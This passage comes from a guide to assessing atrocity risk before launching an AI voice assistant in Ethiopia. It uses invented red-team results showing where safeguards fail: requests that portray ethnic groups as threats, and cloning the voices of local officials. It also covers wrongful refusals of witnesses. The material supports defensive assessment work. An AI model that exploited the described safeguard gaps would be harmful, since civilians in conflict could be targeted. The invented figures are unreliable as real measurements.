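The developer then asks local analysts to describe the conflict. They can start from the two scenarios in the December assessment. In one, war between Ethiopia and Eritrea spreads across northern Ethiopia. In the other, Amhara and Tigrayan forces fight over Western Tigray, which both claim, and carry out ethnic cleansing. The Alliance for Peacebuilding thought either scenario could happen alone or fuel the other.

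The analysts should come from more than one community and write their first drafts separately. An Amhara analyst and a Tigrayan analyst may honestly disagree about who is threatening whom, and the developer needs to see that disagreement, which a compromise would hide. The analysts also need to record what each possible perpetrator lacks. In the example, a security agency records more Tigrinya phone calls than its staff can listen to, and a local militia has fighters and trucks but no way to spread convincing fake orders from a rival commander.

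### Step 3: from an ability to a risk factor

A pathway is a short account of who would use an ability, what they would do with it and how that could lead to violence. It has to be specific enough for someone to disagree with. "The assistant could be used for disinformation" is too vague to test. The table lists the pathways in the example.

| Ability | Invented pathway | UN risk factor | What would make it unlikely |
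|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a voice | A propagandist fakes a commander's order to attack a village, and a rival militia attacks first | 8, triggering factors | Militias check such recordings with people they trust |
| Transcribing recordings | A security agency searches thousands of calls for people to detain | 5, capacity | The agency already has software that works in Tigrinya |
| Writing and narrating speeches | Activists produce daily broadcasts that present an ethnic group as a threat | 7, preparation | Audiences already hear as much of this as they will listen to |
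| Answering questions | Families follow wrong advice about a road, a clinic or a food delivery | None directly | The assistant uses recent local reports or admits that it doesn't know |

The last pathway does not fit the UN Framework well, because it does not require anyone to intend harm. It belongs in the table because an assessment that considered only incitement would miss the main ways civilians died in the previous Tigray war. ABC News' *Ethiopia risks a wider war. Here are 5 things to know* (2026) reports that researchers at Ghent University estimated that the war caused about 500,000 civilian deaths in Tigray and attributed most of them to famine and the collapse of the health system.

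The assessors also need some evidence for each pathway. For broadcasts, they could cite ADF's *U.N. Advisor Warns of Atrocity Crimes Across Ethiopia* (2023), which quotes an expert named Bizuneh as saying that people had begun to interpret everyday dealings in their villages in light of what was happening on YouTube. This is one person's observation, but it supports the idea that online speech can change how neighbours treat each other.

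### Step 4: testing with people who speak the language

Local experts write the test requests, because a developer's staff would probably ask only for obvious incitement. Tesfa and Van Reisen (2024), in *Discourse Analysis of Hate speech Disseminated in the Tigray War*, found that speakers had portrayed Tigrayans as a threat to the country, and that this led to open calls for their extermination, which some described as a "solution". The tests should therefore include requests to describe a group as a threat, even if they don't mention violence. The testers can also use slurs recorded during the last war, such as those in the World Peace Foundation's *Atrocity Alert*, and add newer ones.

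Ordinary mistakes can also be dangerous. In a war, a translation that drops the "not" from "the road is not safe" could kill someone. McElhinney and colleagues' *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (2026) advises testers to look for dropped negations and subtle mistranslations, which a supplier's own benchmarks may not reveal.

The next table shows the invented results, with 300 requests for each figure.

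| Test | English | Amharic | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write open calls for violence | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| Refuses to portray an ethnic group as a threat | 93% | 74% | 58% |
| Refuses to copy a national leader's voice | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Refuses to copy a local official's voice | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| Transcribes a spoken warning without changing its meaning | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| Helps a witness record an account of an attack | 97% | 90% | 81% |

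A test limited to open calls for violence and national leaders would have made the assistant look fairly safe. It does worst on local officials because the developer's list of protected voices contains presidents and ministers but no district administrators or militia commanders. The last row measures wrongful refusals. In Tigrinya, the assistant turns away almost one in five people trying to document an atrocity, so making it refuse more often would harm some of the people it should protect.

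With 300 requests, the 58% could be about six percentage points too high or too low. Even if the assistant had refused all 300, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, which would matter if propagandists made thousands of attempts. Tigrinya speakers should also check a sample of the scores, because the labelling software in the headline trial was wrong about a fifth of the time in English and would probably do worse in Tigrinya.

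### Steps 5 and 6: added risk and the release options

The assessors give the same requests to the tools that people in Ethiopia can already use. In the example, several chatbots write propaganda in both Amharic and Tigrinya, and two services copy voices well in Amharic, but none copies them convincingly in Tigrinya. The new assistant would therefore add little to the supply of written propaganda and much more to that of fake Tigrinya recordings.

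The answer also depends on the user. A security agency that can hire Tigrinya speakers could still gain from the assistant because it transcribes much faster. If a person needs four hours to transcribe one hour of audio, 10,000 hours of recorded calls would take 40,000 hours of work, or about 20 people for a year. The assistant could do it in days. An agency that only had enough staff to follow known opponents could then search everyone's calls.

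It is tempting to turn these judgements into a probability. For the fake order from a commander, the assessors could multiply the number of attempts by the chance that each later stage succeeds. With invented figures of 20 attempts a year, a 90% chance that the assistant complies, a 10% chance that the recording spreads widely, a 20% chance that an armed group believes it and a 5% chance that the group then carries out an attack it would not otherwise have made, the result is:

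$$20 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.018 \text{ extra attacks a year}$$

Only the 90% figure comes from a test. The other four are guesses, and if each could be three times too high or too low, the true result could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 1.5 attacks a year. That range runs from negligible to intolerable, so the third premise fails if it means assessors can put a useful number on the added risk.

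Even when assessors can't say how large a danger is, they can often tell which change would reduce it most. For example, if the developer extended its protections to local officials and the assistant then complied only 5% of the time, this pathway's contribution would fall by about 94%, whatever the other four figures are. The reduction would be smaller if propagandists responded by trying more often.

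They can then compare the release options. The judgements in this table are also invented.

| Option | Main dangers that remain | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Launch everything | Fake Tigrinya recordings and mass transcription | Nothing |
| Leave out voice copying and limit each account to an hour of transcription a day | Hostile speeches, wrong answers and small-scale transcription | Personal voices, which could help people who have lost their speech, and long transcripts |
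| Start with hospitals, newsrooms and aid groups | Wrong answers, and exposure of the list of approved users | Public access for several months |
| Launch in Amharic only | The same dangers in Amharic | Everything, for people who speak only Tigrinya |
| Don't launch | Those from tools already available | The whole service |

A developer might launch only in Amharic as a precaution, because the test results in Tigrinya are worse. Many Tigrayans could still see the choice as taking the federal government's side, since Amharic is that government's working language. Ordinary product reviewers would probably not notice this, which is a good reason to apply conflict sensitivity when comparing the options.

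### Steps 7 and 8: a decision with triggers attached

A senior manager outside the product team makes the decision and signs a record of it. In the example, she chooses on 1 September to launch in both languages without voice copying and with limited transcription. Her record gives the evidence, the options she rejected and the date the decision expires. It also includes one analyst's objection that even an hour of transcription a day was too much because an agency could open hundreds of accounts.

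McElhinney and colleagues recommend a "Transparency Card", a single document that records a system's purpose, risks, safeguards and decisions in a form that affected people can read. A developer could publish a similar record after removing details that would help someone bypass the safeguards or identify the analysts.

She also approves a set of triggers, much like the thresholds in humanitarian anticipatory action.

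| Invented trigger | Response agreed in advance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal and regional forces fight for more than a day | The manager reviews the launch | 48 hours |
| The government loses an important town or base | Staff watch for requests that target minorities anywhere in the country | 24 hours |
| An internet shutdown lasts three days | Any new launch stops until users there can complain | Immediately |
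| Two local partners report the same new slur or rumour | Testers add it to the tests, and engineers update the safeguards | 24 hours |

Government losses trigger a response because research that the World Peace Foundation cites found that threats to a government, including battlefield defeats, commonly set off mass atrocities. The foundation was worried about Tigrayan civilians and Oromo detainees in areas the government controlled, so the response has to cover the whole country, including cities far from the fighting.

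Federal and Tigrayan forces did resume fighting on 23 September 2026, eight days before the imaginary launch. That week, Tigrayan forces seized the airport in Mekelle, Tigray's capital, and a monitoring group reported internet disruption across the north. allAfrica's *No Regard for Civilians as Fighting in Ethiopia Continues* (2026) reports that communications there were still largely down on 29 September. At least two of the triggers would have applied within a week. The shutdown would also have met one of the SAFE AI conditions for holding back, since people in Tigray would have had no practical way to challenge a harmful answer.

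The war also made part of the analysts' December assessment out of date. Its second scenario has Amhara and Tigrayan forces fighting each other, but the real war began with the Tigray People's Liberation Front and six other opposition groups, including an Amhara movement, allied against the federal government. ABC News reports that Tigrayan and Amhara forces had been on opposite sides in the previous war. The assessment was right that northern Ethiopia was close to conflict, but tests based on it might focus on hatred between Amharas and Tigrayans and include too few requests in which either group is accused of disloyalty to the state.

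In the example, the manager postpones the launch in both languages until 1 November and asks the analysts to rewrite their description. allAfrica's *Renewed Conflict in Tigray Raises Fears of a New Humanitarian Emergency* (2026) reported that the federal army controlled much of eastern and central Tigray by mid-October, and its *Renewed Fighting in Tigray Pushes Its Fragile Healthcare System Closer to Collapse* (2026) reported that fighting had overwhelmed hospitals in Mekelle. This makes the decision harder, because people might now need medical information in Tigrinya more than ever, but mistakes would be more dangerous and many people might still be unable to connect. The manager could reasonably offer the assistant first to medical charities whose staff can check its answers. The procedure requires her to reconsider by a fixed date but leaves the choice to her.

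### Step 9: complaints from people who never used the system

After a launch, staff monitor requests for signs of the pathways in the table and run a small part of the language tests every week. They also need a way to hear from people outside the company. McElhinney and colleagues argue in *SAFE AI Framework* that AI, unlike many other tools, often affects people who never interact with it. Someone whose call a security agency transcribed, or whose voice a propagandist copied, may never have used the assistant, so a complaints form inside the app would exclude them. A phone number, a messaging account and several trusted local organisations would reach more of these people, and partners abroad could pass on complaints during a shutdown.

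The right remedy depends on the harm. If the assistant gave wrong advice about a road, the developer could send a correction to everyone who had asked about it. If someone copied a person's voice, the developer could publicly confirm that the recording was fake, close the account and preserve evidence for investigators. The developer could also pay for practical help, such as moving a threatened person to safety. Remedy can't replace the earlier steps, because it can't undo a death.

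Monitoring records could also help someone hunt people who had asked about roads out of Mekelle. In the example, the developer therefore separates phone numbers from conversations after 24 hours and keeps only what it needs to investigate a complaint. This makes it harder to send corrections, so staff have to check answers about urgent dangers the same day.

### The people who do the assessment

The analysts and testers could be in more danger than anyone else at the company. *A Guide to Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Impact Assessments (HRIAs) in Fragile Areas*, by the consultancy INCAS (Veisalova, 2024), stresses that gathering data is itself an intervention. The choice of questions and interviewers can provoke suspicion, and some groups may use the interviews to deliver threats.

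AI testing creates a further risk for the testers. If the police searched the laptop of a tester in Addis Ababa, they might find many requests for ethnic propaganda in her own words, and she could have trouble proving that she was trying to prevent incitement. The developer could keep the files on servers abroad, leave testers' names out of its records and let them stop at any time without losing pay. It could also hire Tigrinya speakers who live outside Ethiopia, though people who left ten years ago may not know the current slurs. It is probably best to have a team abroad write most of the requests and a few people in Ethiopia check, through a secure channel, whether the language is up to date.

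A proper assessment would include fair pay for the people who contribute to it. McElhinney and colleagues call it "participation washing" when organisations rely on communities' unpaid work or consult them without giving them real authority. Their fieldwork in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya, suggested that the main obstacle was the imbalance of power between aid providers and recipients rather than people's lack of knowledge about AI. The imbalance between an AI company and a displaced Tigrayan is at least as large. The company could reduce it by letting a panel of local organisations require a formal review, which the company would have to answer in writing.

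Independence is harder to arrange, because the developer pays for the assessment and wants to launch. It might also have other interests to protect. *Ethiopia on the Brink*, published by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, describes allegations that the UAE supports an RSF training camp in Ethiopia, which the UAE denies. A developer with a data centre in the UAE might want its analysts to leave those allegations out. An outside body could choose the analysts, pay them from a fund financed by several developers, and have the right to publish a summary even if the developer objects. The developer would still decide whether to launch.

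### Cost and speed

A rough budget for the Ethiopian assessment might look like this. All the rates are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local analysts | 4 people × 20 days × $400 | $32,000 |
| Language testers | 12 people × 15 days × $200 | $36,000 |
| Independent lead assessor | 60 days × $800 | $48,000 |
| Security, translation and counselling | Lump sum | $34,000 |
| **Total** | | **$150,000** |

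At that price, first assessments for 30 countries would cost $4.5 million. Assessments for countries such as Nigeria or India would cost more because they would need tests in many more than two languages. A small company or university lab could not pay for 30 assessments and would need to share them.

Time is the bigger problem, because developers often update models within weeks. An assessment that starts when a model is ready will either delay the release or finish too late to influence it. To avoid this, analysts can do steps 1 and 2 and a first draft of step 3 before a model exists, then revise them every few months, because these steps depend mostly on the country and on broad AI abilities such as copying voices. When a new model is ready, testers need to repeat only steps 4 and 5. If the test set is already written, 12 people might do that in three days for about $7,200.

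This would not work for an ability that nobody had foreseen. If a new model could hold thousands of phone calls at once, the analysts would have to work out new pathways. Until they had finished, the developer should withhold that feature in the countries concerned, but it could still release the rest of the model there.

### Why atrocities averted are the wrong measure

No developer could test whether its assessment worked by checking whether fewer mass killings begin, although that is the obvious measure.

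Suppose every developer followed the procedure in the 30 highest-risk countries and new mass killings there fell by 20%, which is far more than anyone should expect. Those countries have about 1.57 onsets in an average year, so the average would fall to 1.256. The time needed to distinguish that fall from chance is:

$$T = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{1.57} + 0.84\sqrt{1.256}}{1.57 - 1.256}\right)^2 \approx 117 \text{ years}$$

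The square roots reflect how much the number of onsets varies by chance from year to year. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If researchers accepted a 50% chance, they would need about 60 years. The calculation assumes that they know the original average exactly and that nothing else changes in the meantime. For one country with a typical risk for the top 30, an 80% chance of detection would take 30 times as long as for the whole group, or about 3,500 years.

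A massacre in Ethiopia would be weak evidence against the assessment, because the war that began in September 2026 had causes that no voice assistant could have removed.

Developers need measures that change faster and that their own work can affect. Refusal rates are the easiest. If an update raised the share of Tigrinya incitement requests that the assistant refuses from 80% to 95%, about 73 different requests to each version would give the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Other useful measures include:

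- the time between a local partner's report and a fix, in each language
- the share of complaints that staff resolve within three days, with separate figures for people who never used the product
- the number of harmful requests that monitoring missed, judging by secret test requests from the developer's own staff
- the share of assessments that changed something about a release

If 30 assessments in a row changed nothing, they were probably a formality. But a developer could improve its score on the last measure by making trivial changes.

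The developer can also check the analysts' judgements by asking each of them to estimate the probability of specific events over the next three months, such as the discovery of a fake recording of a Tigrayan commander made with the assistant. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave 20% to an event that happened would score 0.64 on it, and one who gave 80% would score 0.04. After a few dozen forecasts, the developer would have some idea which analysts' pathways to take seriously.

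### Trying the procedure on a past case

A developer could also test the procedure on the Tigray war that began in November 2020. There was no AI voice assistant to assess then, so the assessors would study Facebook, using only information available by the end of October. They would have to exclude an assessment that PPWG (2020), a coalition of human rights and peace groups, prepared for the US government's atrocity early-warning task force, because it dates from December.

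Step 1 would probably have worked for Ethiopia, but only narrowly. Fox's *Urgent Action Needed to Prevent Further Mass Atrocities in Ethiopia* reports that the country was 10th on the Early Warning Project's 2019–20 list, up from 32nd a year earlier. A developer that used the earlier list and studied only the top 30 would have left Ethiopia out. The Conversation's *Mass atrocities in Ethiopia expose the limitations of early warning tools* also concludes that risk assessments had pointed to the danger before the war.

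Step 4 would be more revealing. Any assessor who followed the procedure would have had to test in Tigrinya, and would almost certainly have found that Meta's hate-speech detection software did not cover it. It is harder to say whether the assessors would have listed the right pathways. They should get credit if they predicted speech that framed Tigrayans as a threat, and lose credit if they missed the communications blackout that cut people off from reliable information.

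Anyone qualified to assess Ethiopia knows what happened there, so hindsight would make the test too easy. The developer should therefore include countries that ranked similarly at the time but had no new mass killing, and count the restrictions that the assessors would have recommended there too. It should also set the pass mark beforehand. For example, the assessors might have to find at least half of the product failures that later came to light, without recommending that any country lose the whole service.
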